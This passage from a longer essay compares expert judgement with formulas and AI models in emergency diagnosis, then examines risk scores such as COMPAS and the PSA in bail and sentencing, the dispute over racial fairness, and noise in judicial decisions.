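Some experts do pick up signals that no formula contains. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't say at first how they did it, so researchers went through specific incidents with them and worked out which signs they were using. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and then turned them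 into a training programme.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped assess candidates for officer training. He watched field tests, interviewed each candidate and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, which he later called the illusion of validity.

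Since confidence feels the same whether or not there is skill behind it, Kahneman and Klein propose judging an expert's intuition by the conditions in which the expert learned it. They set two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough that the available signs really do go with particular outcomes.
- The expert must have had a chance to learn those patterns, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

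Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable.

The intensive care nurses met both conditions, because an infected baby shows real signs of infection and a blood test soon shows whether the nurse was right. A psychologist who forecasts violence may wait years to learn whether the forecast was right, or never learn. Doctors fall in between, and how far the same doctor's intuition can be trusted may vary from one task to the next. An emergency doctor learns within minutes whether a drug has raised a patient's blood pressure, but often never hears what happened to a patient who went home.

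Someone building a formula also needs outcomes, but can collect them from thousands of patients at many hospitals. The doctor who saw a patient doesn't have to have learned the result, as long as somebody recorded it. This gives formulas an advantage where patterns are real but too weak for one person to notice over a career. They don't have this advantage with signs that nobody has written down, like the ones the nurses were using.

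### A language model in the emergency department

In the Hodgkin's study, doctors still had to look at the biopsies and turn what they saw into numbers. Dawes thought experts would still be needed to know what to look for. A language model can do some of this work because it can read a patient's notes without anyone first turning them into numbers.

The most thorough comparison so far is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. Its main experiment used the records of 76 real patients, chosen at random, from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each used the records to list up to five possible diagnoses at three points: at triage on arrival, when a nurse or other health worker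 decides how urgent the case is; after an emergency doctor had seen the patient; and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

Two other attending physicians then scored the lists from 0 to 5, without knowing which came from a person. When asked to identify the source, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

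| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The researchers found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. At triage the model was right in 51 cases, against 42 and 38 for the two doctors. At admission it was right in 62, against 60 and 53, so the doctors differed more from each other than the better one did from the model. It is hard to say how o1 would rank among doctors in general, because the comparison included only two, both specialists in internal medicine, who don't normally do triage.

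Still, the model did best relative to the doctors when the least information was available. Defenders of expert judgement might have predicted the opposite, since a doctor's experience is supposed to help most when information is scarce.

The paper's other five experiments used written cases and o1-preview, an earlier version of the model. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78% of the time, and its first suggestion was correct 52% of the time. In an exercise that scored explanations of a diagnosis, it got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must rule out. On six unpublished cases, it scored 97% and doctors using ordinary reference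 tools scored 74%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

In another experiment, 553 clinicians estimated a patient's probability of disease before and after a test. Their estimates varied far more than the model's, as one would expect from research in Meehl's tradition.

The largest gap came from five cases about what to do next for a patient, where o1-preview scored 89% and doctors with ordinary resources scored 34%. In the published letter *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that this gap can't be clearly attributed to the model's superiority. A marking scheme that awards points for each item mentioned can reward length as well as quality. Five cases is also a very small sample, and the doctors' scores came from an earlier study.

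The published paper is more cautious than its first version. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reported on 79 emergency patients and claimed "superhuman" performance in every experiment. The version in *Science* has 76 patients, no longer uses the word "superhuman", and calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept. It notes that emergency doctors are often deciding how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and may not need the exact diagnosis.

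The experiment also used text alone, so neither o1 nor the doctors could see the patient's colour or hear how distressed he was. This put the doctors at a greater disadvantage, because they normally rely heavily on seeing and hearing patients. But o1 still depended on people who could do both. It could take a patient's sweating into account only if a nurse had thought it worth writing down, so Dawes's division of labour remains in a changed form.

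### Newer models and harder tests

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, which Thomas Buckley, one of the study's lead authors, called "kind of like ancient history" in remarks quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. His team expects newer models to do as well or better. That is reasonable for written cases, but studies of other tasks and models have had more mixed results.

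*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, Greece, a far larger sample than 76. The best two matched the urgency level that the hospital's doctors had assigned in 61.7% of cases, while the fast version of GPT-5 did badly on every measure. The study took the doctors' decisions as the correct answers, so a model that was right when a doctor was wrong would have been marked wrong. The results therefore can't show who was right when the models and the doctors disagreed.

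Easy cases create a different problem, because a test can't show much difference between doctors and models when both score above 90%. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, doctors diagnosed 92% of emergency cases correctly, and three versions of ChatGPT diagnosed between 97% and 99% correctly. The paper found no clear evidence that the models were better.

Models may also do well on published cases because those cases were in their training data. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. It also cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI models averaged 52.1% accuracy and expert doctors scored 15.8% higher, though most of those models were weaker than o1. Brodeur and colleagues checked for the same problem by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on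 journal cases from before and after its training cutoff. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a drop that was not significant. The emergency records were private, so memorising published cases wouldn't have helped with them.

Medical images have been harder for AI models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which five leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, read the same brain scan. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel for bleeding in the brain, and put it on the wrong side. Doctors treat these two conditions very differently, so the mistake could be catastrophic. A single scan is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen, and developers have since replaced these models.

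Toma and Yusupov also argue more generally that a model trained on a population can estimate one patient's risk but can't provide the certainty that a diagnosis requires, so clinical judgement has to fill the gap. But doctors don't provide that certainty either. The two physicians in Boston missed about half the diagnoses at triage, and a doctor's experience also comes from other patients. If the best available estimate is 87%, a doctor's feeling of certainty doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be right.

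But average accuracy doesn't show who gets the wrong answers or how much harm each mistake does. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the Boston study doesn't analyse where o1 failed. Its mistakes might have been concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English. Harm matters too. If two systems each assessed 1,000 people with chest pain, one might get 900 right but send home ten people with heart attacks, while the other got 880 right and sent home only one. Most patients would prefer the second system, even though it is less accurate. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London adds, in the same collection, that language models can be wrong in fluent, confident prose, which makes their errors more dangerous because readers are less likely to question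 them.

Emergency departments are also only a small part of medicine. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the Boston study, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model would probably not have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. He and his colleagues want, and plan to run, prospective trials that follow patients from the moment of the decision and record what happens to them. No patient's treatment depended on the answers in the Boston experiment. A more accurate list of diagnoses helps a patient only if it leads to better care, and it could also lead to unnecessary tests.

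Premise 2 therefore has good support on the narrow task of naming a disease from written notes. A hospital would need a reason to ignore such a model's suggestions at triage. Letting the model make the decision is a much larger step, because the evidence would have to cover examining patients, acting on a diagnosis and dealing with the consequences.

### After the diagnosis

Even with a perfect diagnosis, the best treatment can depend on what the patient values. Suppose a man has a slow-growing tumour, and everyone agrees on the odds. With surgery, 95 out of 100 such patients are alive after ten years, but 30 become permanently incontinent. With regular monitoring, 94 are alive and 5 are incontinent. Surgery therefore prevents one death for every 25 extra cases of incontinence. If these are the only outcomes that matter, surgery is the better choice for him only if he thinks dying within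 ten years is more than 25 times as bad as living with incontinence.

One of the men has young children and wants every chance he can get. The other is 80, swims every morning and fears losing that more than dying. They could reasonably choose different treatments, and a more accurate model of the tumour wouldn't change that. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist at the University of Birmingham, says in the Science Media Centre's collection that the right treatment for one patient may be wrong for another whose medical facts are very similar.

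Medical training doesn't teach doctors how much a particular patient would mind incontinence, so a surgeon who recommends the operation is relying on her own view of how bad it is. A formula could work out which treatment fits each patient, but the patient would have to put a number on how bad incontinence would be. Many people have never thought about such a trade-off before their diagnosis, and some change their minds after talking to someone who has lived with the result.

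## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Bail decisions are closer to medical diagnosis than most criminal court decisions are. In some places the law tells judges to consider only what a defendant is likely to do if released, so a better prediction should lead fairly directly to a better decision. In sentencing, judges must also decide what the offender deserves, which is not a matter of prediction. American courts use risk scores at both stages, and people who argue about the scores often don't say which stage they mean.

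### What goes into a score

COMPAS is a software package that Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. It has dozens of scales, and the ones that matter most to courts estimate the risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of misconduct before trial. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes a version of the pretrial scale with eight inputs: pending charges, the type of offence, past jail sentences of more than 30 days, missed court dates, arrests during earlier pretrial releases, drug history, time in the neighbourhood and employment. The software multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 1 to 10.

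That score is a rank within a comparison group, as Northpointe explains in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Someone who scores 4 looks riskier than 30% of the group and less risky than 60%. An 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Each agency chooses its own comparison group, so the same answers could earn a lower score at an agency that compares people with prisoners than at one that compares them with people on probation. The threshold for detention is a probability, so a judge who sees only "8, high risk" can't tell whether the defendant is above it.

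The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is free, and the points it assigns to each factor are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) now helps courts use it. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine factors to produce three separate results: a score for missing court, based on four of the factors; a score for a new arrest, based on seven; and a warning flag for violence, based on five.

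| | COMPAS pretrial scale (PRRS-II) | Public Safety Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Eight, including job, drug history and time in the neighbourhood | Nine, on age, current charge and past record |
| Target | Missing court or a new felony arrest, combined | Missing court, any new arrest and a new violent arrest, kept apart |
| Output | A score of 1–10 and a level of low, medium or high | Two scores of 1–6 and a violence flag |
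| Weights | Available to licensed users and "stakeholders" | Public |
| Data | 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county | About 750,000 cases from about 300 places |

(Wang and colleagues give 1.5 million cases for the PSA. The lower figure is APPR's.)

The COMPAS scale counts a missed hearing and an arrest for armed robbery as the same kind of failure. A court that considers robbery far worse, and would jail people at a lower risk of it, can't apply that standard using a combined score. The PSA's separate results make this possible, but APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* says that the tool doesn't recommend release or detention. Each place writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release, so two counties can respond differently to the same score.

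Both tools use simple sums. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools now in use rest on older statistical methods, and they found only one working example of more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS still has a reputation as a black box. *Psychological AI*, for example, describes it as using more than 130 undisclosed variables. That may be true of the long questionnaire behind the full package, but the pretrial scale's eight inputs are on record. For California, the company designed a replacement with seven unweighted items, similar to the equal-weight formula Dawes used to outperform an admissions committee.

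### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure risk assessment tools by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. So in about three out of ten such pairs, the person who didn't offend had the higher score. For tools used in sentencing, another review found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 among the larger studies.

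Simple accuracy would be a worse measure than AUC. If only 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that labels everyone safe is right 95% of the time but useless. However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a court with a fixed threshold would jail many more people. Detecting this error requires checking the model's calibration, which means checking whether, for example, about 10% of defendants with an estimated risk of 10% offend. Very few validation studies report calibration.

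An AUC of 0.7 isn't impressive. It could still be better than what judges manage, and that turns out to be difficult to establish.

### Why judges are hard to score

Nobody records a judge's prediction, so researchers have only the decision. When a judge jails a defendant, researchers never learn what the defendant would have done if released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. After seeing them in court, a judge jails 40 and releases 60, of whom 12 (20%) miss a hearing. Nobody can tell from the court's records how many of the other 40 would have missed one if released. At the same 20% rate, 8 of them would have, and releasing all 100 would seem to do little harm. But perhaps the judge noticed that those 40 had nowhere to live or had talked about leaving the state, and 20 of them would have missed a hearing. In that case, the judge had good reason to jail them.

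The same gap affects the tools themselves. Northpointe built its pretrial scale entirely from data on people whom a court had released, and its researchers acknowledged that this could distort the results.

Even for released defendants, the records are imperfect, since re-arrest is only a proxy for crime. Missed court dates are a better test because the court knows who turned up, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use them. But this measure also depends partly on officials' choices, since the PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

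A judge may also care about a different outcome from the one a researcher measures. A judge concerned mainly with violence might reasonably release a shoplifter who is likely to miss court and hold a man accused of a stabbing who is likely to appear. In a study of missed court dates, both decisions would look like mistakes.

### What lenient judges reveal

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way around much of this by studying bail in New York City. The law there limited judges to predicting what defendants would do if released, so they had less room to pursue other aims. The courts also assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The comparison went as follows:

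1. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict misconduct, mainly missing court.
2. They sorted judges by the share of defendants they released. Thanks to the random assignment, lenient and strict judges had seen similar mixes of people.
3. They took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released and used the model to pick out the riskiest for jail, until the share in jail matched the strict judges' share.
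4. They compared the people still free with the people the strict judges had released.

Some invented numbers show why this works. Lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of those miss court. Strict judges release 800 of a similar 1,000, and 112 miss court. The researchers take the 900 released by the lenient judges and remove the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 45 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 include 90 who did. Both approaches jail 200 defendants, but 90 miss court under the model and 112 under the strict judges. The researchers don't have to guess how anyone would behave, because all 900 were actually released.

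This comparison covers only the jailing of people whom lenient judges released. The researchers also wanted to know whom the model could safely release, but they had no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. They had to make assumptions about those outcomes, and they tried several to allow for the possibility that judges had noticed real danger signs that weren't in the data.

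In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the model would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A city could choose either of these or a mixture, but not both in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, but the researchers found reductions in every category they looked at, including violent crime. They also found that a city could get these gains while reducing racial disparities.

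The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges took their extra detainees from all over the risk list, rather than starting with the riskiest defendants and working further down than lenient judges did. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people facing a serious one as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, much as Goldberg's models of clinicians had done better than the clinicians.

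These results don't show that the tools courts actually use would do as well. The researchers built a complicated model for the study, and no judge used it. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts do use, is a simpler point scale with nine factors. In a field trial, following its recommendations would have produced more errors than judges made without it.

### Testing one judge at a time

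Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges, which assumes that they wanted much the same thing and were equally good at assessing defendants in person. If lenient judges are instead lenient because they are unusually good at spotting people who will return to court, the defendants they release are safer than their records suggest, and the comparison makes the model look better than it is.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan dropped these assumptions in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022). The paper tests whether any attitude to jail and missed court dates, combined with any private information, could explain each New York judge's decisions. The test compares groups of defendants with different records but the same race, so that a preference about race can't explain the difference, and checks whether the judge ranked them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge releases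 people from one group who then miss court 50% of the time, but jails people from another group who would have missed it only 30% of the time, even on the worst assumption the data allow. A harsh judge and a lenient one could disagree about how many people to jail, but neither has a reason to jail lower-risk defendants before higher-risk ones.

By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes, and the figure is the same in the published version (2024). It is a share of judges, not of decisions, and it is a minimum because the test may not be strong enough to detect other judges' mistakes. The test also depends on some assumptions, such as that a defendant's past record affects a judge only through the estimate of risk. If judges jailed people with long records because they thought such people deserved it, the reversed ranking would not prove an error in prediction.

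The mistakes came mostly at the extremes, where judges didn't distinguish enough between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. Rambachan then estimated the effect of replacing judges with an algorithm, using a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained. Replacing judges only in those extreme cases never made results worse, and in some versions improved them by 20%. The effect of replacing judges in every case depended on how much weight each part of the measure got, and with some weightings, results were up to 25% worse.

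### Volunteers against COMPAS

Researchers can also get comparable predictions by asking people directly. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed online volunteers short descriptions of real defendants, including their age, sex and criminal record, and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The pooled answers were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. *Psychological AI* concludes that COMPAS, which has been used on more than a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid people with little or no experience.

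But the volunteers found out after every answer whether they had been right. Quick, clear feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, and bail judges hardly ever get it. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. In three other datasets, algorithms outperformed people. The gap was especially large when participants stopped getting feedback, and algorithms also outperformed people when the case descriptions included more risk factors.

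The volunteers also had the advantage of a summary containing only relevant facts, while a judge sees police reports, a victim's statement and a defendant who may look frightened or insolent. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that judges can match COMPAS, but better evidence against paying for it, since a few facts about age and past record seem to account for most of what anyone can predict.

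### The dispute over race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later criminal records for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who didn't reoffend within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

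Northpointe replied that ProPublica had looked at the wrong numbers. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely it is to be right. Among defendants with a medium or high score, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so by that standard the scores were nearly as likely to be right for one group as for the other.

Both sides' figures were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg with two co-authors soon proved that when one group reoffends more often than the other, the two standards can't both be met except in special cases.

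The reason is arithmetic. Suppose the base rate, the share of people who will offend, is 50% in one group of 1,000 people and 20% in another. Suppose also that in each group a tool flags 60% of the people who will offend, and that 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will offend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
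| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| People who won't offend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these flagged wrongly | 40% | 10% |

The last row shows the false-positive rate, the figure ProPublica objected to. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't offend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

The general rule takes only a few steps. Let b be the base rate, t the share of offenders who are flagged and v the share of flags that are correct. Out of every N people, t × b × N are correctly flagged offenders. These make up a share v of all the flags, so the number of wrong flags is t × b × N × (1 − v) / v. Dividing by the (1 − b) × N people who won't offend gives

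false-positive rate = t × (1 − v)/v × b/(1 − b)

If t and v are the same in two groups, the false-positive rates can match only if b is also the same, the tool makes no wrong flags, or it identifies no reoffenders. Broward County's figures fit the formula. The base rates were roughly 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The tool also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which widened the gap in false-positive rates.

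Neither COMPAS nor the PSA uses race as an input, but leaving it out doesn't solve this problem. Age, for example, carries some of the same information, because Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones.

### Which standard should a court use?

A woman in the first group who isn't going to offend has a 40% chance of being flagged, compared with 10% if she were in the other group, and a flag could make her lose a job or her home. Knowing that the flags are equally reliable for both groups wouldn't comfort her. On this view, a court owes the most to people who would have done nothing wrong, and it should spread the risk of mistakes evenly among them.

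To equalize the two rates, though, the court would generally need a different threshold for each group. It could then treat two defendants with the same 60% risk differently because of their group. Under the threshold formula, the court would be counting a needless detention as worse in one group than in the other. Many people who think the 40% figure is unjust would object to that too.

A weakness in Northpointe's defence is that the base rates come from police and court records. Suppose two groups commit the same number of crimes, but the police patrol the first group's streets much more heavily and make more arrests there. A tool could predict arrests equally well in both groups, and so pass Northpointe's test, while giving the first group higher scores even though its members behave no worse. People who trust the records will therefore find Northpointe's standard more persuasive than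 people who don't. Better data on unreported crime could narrow that part of the disagreement, but how to weigh a fair chance for the innocent against equal treatment for people at equal risk would remain a question of values.

Validation studies have mostly used the company's standard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. They warn that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

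The same arithmetic applies to judges who don't use risk scores, because any judge who jails some people and releases others has a false-positive rate for each group, whether or not anyone calculates it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of judges in New York to estimate average risk by race. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. Decisions also depend heavily on which judge hears the case. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found that magistrates in Harris County, Texas, agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time.

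### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 Eric Loomis was driving a car that the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, connected with a shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

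Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the score because Northpointe kept its method secret, that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case instead of statistics about other people, and that the tool wrongly took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him on every point. It noted that he could check the answers about his own record, and it accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite some support for this from research in which treating women like men overstated women's risk of reoffending.

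But the court also restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may consult one when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or what conditions of supervision to set. A judge may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score has to carry written warnings that:

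- the company doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores come from data about groups and can't identify a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies have asked whether the scores put too many minority offenders in the high-risk group;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.

The warnings are accurate but hard for a judge to apply. A judge who reads that studies have questioned the scores of minority offenders still doesn't know whether a particular offender's 8 should be a 6. Permitted and forbidden uses of the scores are also hard to separate. If a high score helps persuade a judge that someone can't live safely in the community, the main alternative is prison, so the score has helped put him there. The rule that no score may be decisive can do little to prevent this, because a judge can nearly always give other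 reasons.

### Risk and desert

At a bail hearing, a judge who has to consider only risk can use a good score largely as it is. In sentencing, the same fact can be a reason for both a longer and a shorter sentence. Youth is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises the PSA's score for a new arrest. Yet many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, because he is less able to control himself. If a judge lengthens his sentence because of a high score, his youth counts against him, perhaps without the judge realising it.

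An unemployed defendant may be more likely to miss a hearing, and a court can respond with a reminder or a bus ticket. It is much harder to justify keeping an unemployed thief in prison longer than a thief with a job. Even someone who thinks prison is partly there to prevent crime may feel that the extra months punish the thief for being out of work.

A partial solution is to let desert set the most severe sentence and use risk only to reduce it. An offender with a high score then gets the sentence the crime deserves, while one with a low score may avoid prison. Virginia introduced a risk tool in 2003 with a similar purpose, to send fewer low-risk people to prison. A simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe suggests that following the tool's recommendations every time would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. The estimate is tentative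 because the researchers had to assume that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. Fairness is also a problem, because two people who commit the same crime can still get different sentences based on their predicted behaviour. The one who goes to prison may not accept that as a legitimate reason for the other's lighter sentence.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Risk scores are routine in American courts. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as using the Public Safety Assessment statewide, along with many counties and cities elsewhere, and counts hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The judge makes the final decision in every case. For sentencing, judges receive scores in a report that a probation officer writes. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence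 Investigation Report* (2017) is a manual for officers on how to include COMPAS in these reports. The effect on outcomes seems small so far, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe it as modest at most.

In December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a broader plan, the Judicial AI Roadmap, which will be carried out in stages. Its tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed the Korean research that would inform such systems and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. No study had authors from both fields, and none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model. They recommend starting with simple models whose reasoning a lawyer can follow, and letting the principle that punishment must match blame shape the design from the beginning.

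Much of that research tries to predict court judgments rather than reoffending. A model trained on past sentences can show a judge what other judges have usually given for a similar crime. That might help a judge whose sentences differ from the norm, but like Facebook's suicide-risk system, the model would repeat the mistakes in the human judgments it was trained on.

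## Consistency: treating like cases alike

Two people who commit the same crime can get very different sentences because different judges hear their cases. Supporters of algorithms regard this as a separate reason to use a formula, even one that predicts no better than a judge:

1. Courts should treat like cases alike.
2. Judges often treat like cases differently.
3. A formula gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same.
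4. So courts would be fairer if they followed a formula.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and premise 3 is true of any point scale. But a formula can be wrong in the same way every time, and two cases with the same inputs may still differ in something that matters.

### Noise and bias

If a court's judges give sentences that are two years too long on average, the court has a bias. If they also give different sentences for the same case, it has noise. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), combine the two with a standard formula from statistics. Write the error in each decision as B + d, where B is the bias and d is the difference between that decision and the average one. The square of the error is B² + 2Bd + d². The middle term averages out to zero, because the values of d add up to zero. Noise is the standard deviation of the decisions, so the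 average of d² is the noise squared, and

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 10 years. Half the judges give 15 years and half give 9. Their average is 12, so the bias is 2 years. Every sentence is 3 years from that average, so the noise is 3 years. The table compares these judges with two fixed rules.

| | Sentence | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
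| Judges | 15 or 9 years | 2 | 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| First rule | Always 12 years | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Second rule | Always 14 years | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The first rule is as biased as the judges but does much better because it has no noise. The second is also perfectly consistent but does worse than the judges. A uniform rule does better than the judges only if its bias is below √13 (about 3.6) years.

The formula has values built into it. It counts a sentence that is four years too long as sixteen times as bad as one that is a year too long, and it counts leniency and harshness as equally bad. It also assumes that there is a right sentence, and people who disagree about punishment will not agree on what that is.

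Researchers can give several judges the same file to measure noise without settling that disagreement, but they can't measure bias this way. A study that finds a lot of noise therefore shows that some uniform rule would do better than the judges, but not that the proposed rule would.

### How much experts vary

In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Kevin Clancy and colleagues (1981) asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only 3 of them. In one fraud case, the average prison term was 8.5 years, and one judge imposed a life sentence. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculate from the data that the average sentence was 7 years and two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on average.

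Some of this variation comes from judges who are harsh or lenient overall. *Noise* calls this level noise and puts it at 2.4 years. The rest, also about 2.4 years, is mostly pattern noise, which arises when a judge is unusually hard on one kind of offender and unusually easy on another. The squares of the two amounts add up to the square of the total, which is about 3.4 years. A court could reduce level noise by telling harsh judges that they are harsh. Pattern noise is harder to correct, since a judge's average sentence may be ordinary while their sentences for robbery are far out of line.

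In court, judges hear much more than a short written file contains, and some of the 208 may have filled the gaps with different assumptions. That could make them look noisier than they are. This is less of a problem in the insurance audit that *Noise* describes, where executives wrote realistic files and the company's own underwriters set premiums for them. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, which is the gap between a premium of $9,500 and one of $16,700. These errors don't cancel out, because the company loses the customer if the premium is too high and loses money on the policy if it is too low.

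Court records can show how much a decision depends on which judge hears the case. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians who applied at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Their cases were not all alike, but it is hard to believe that nearly all the weak ones went to one judge.

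The best-known study of inconsistent judges is weaker evidence than any of these. In 2011 Shai Danziger and two co-authors reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random, since prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come just before a break. Favourable rulings also take longer, and Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that much of the drop could appear if boards avoided starting a long hearing shortly before a break, so hunger may have had little to do with it.

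### An earlier attempt to replace discretion

The American judge Marvin Frankel complained about noise in sentencing long before anyone proposed a learned model for it. In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), he objected that federal law let judges choose almost any sentence and didn't require them to explain it. In one example that *Noise* retells, two men with no criminal record cashed counterfeit cheques, one for $58.40 and the other for $35.20. The first got fifteen years in prison and the second thirty days. Frankel wanted a commission to write rules and a checklist that graded the relevant factors by number where possible, and he thought computers might help.

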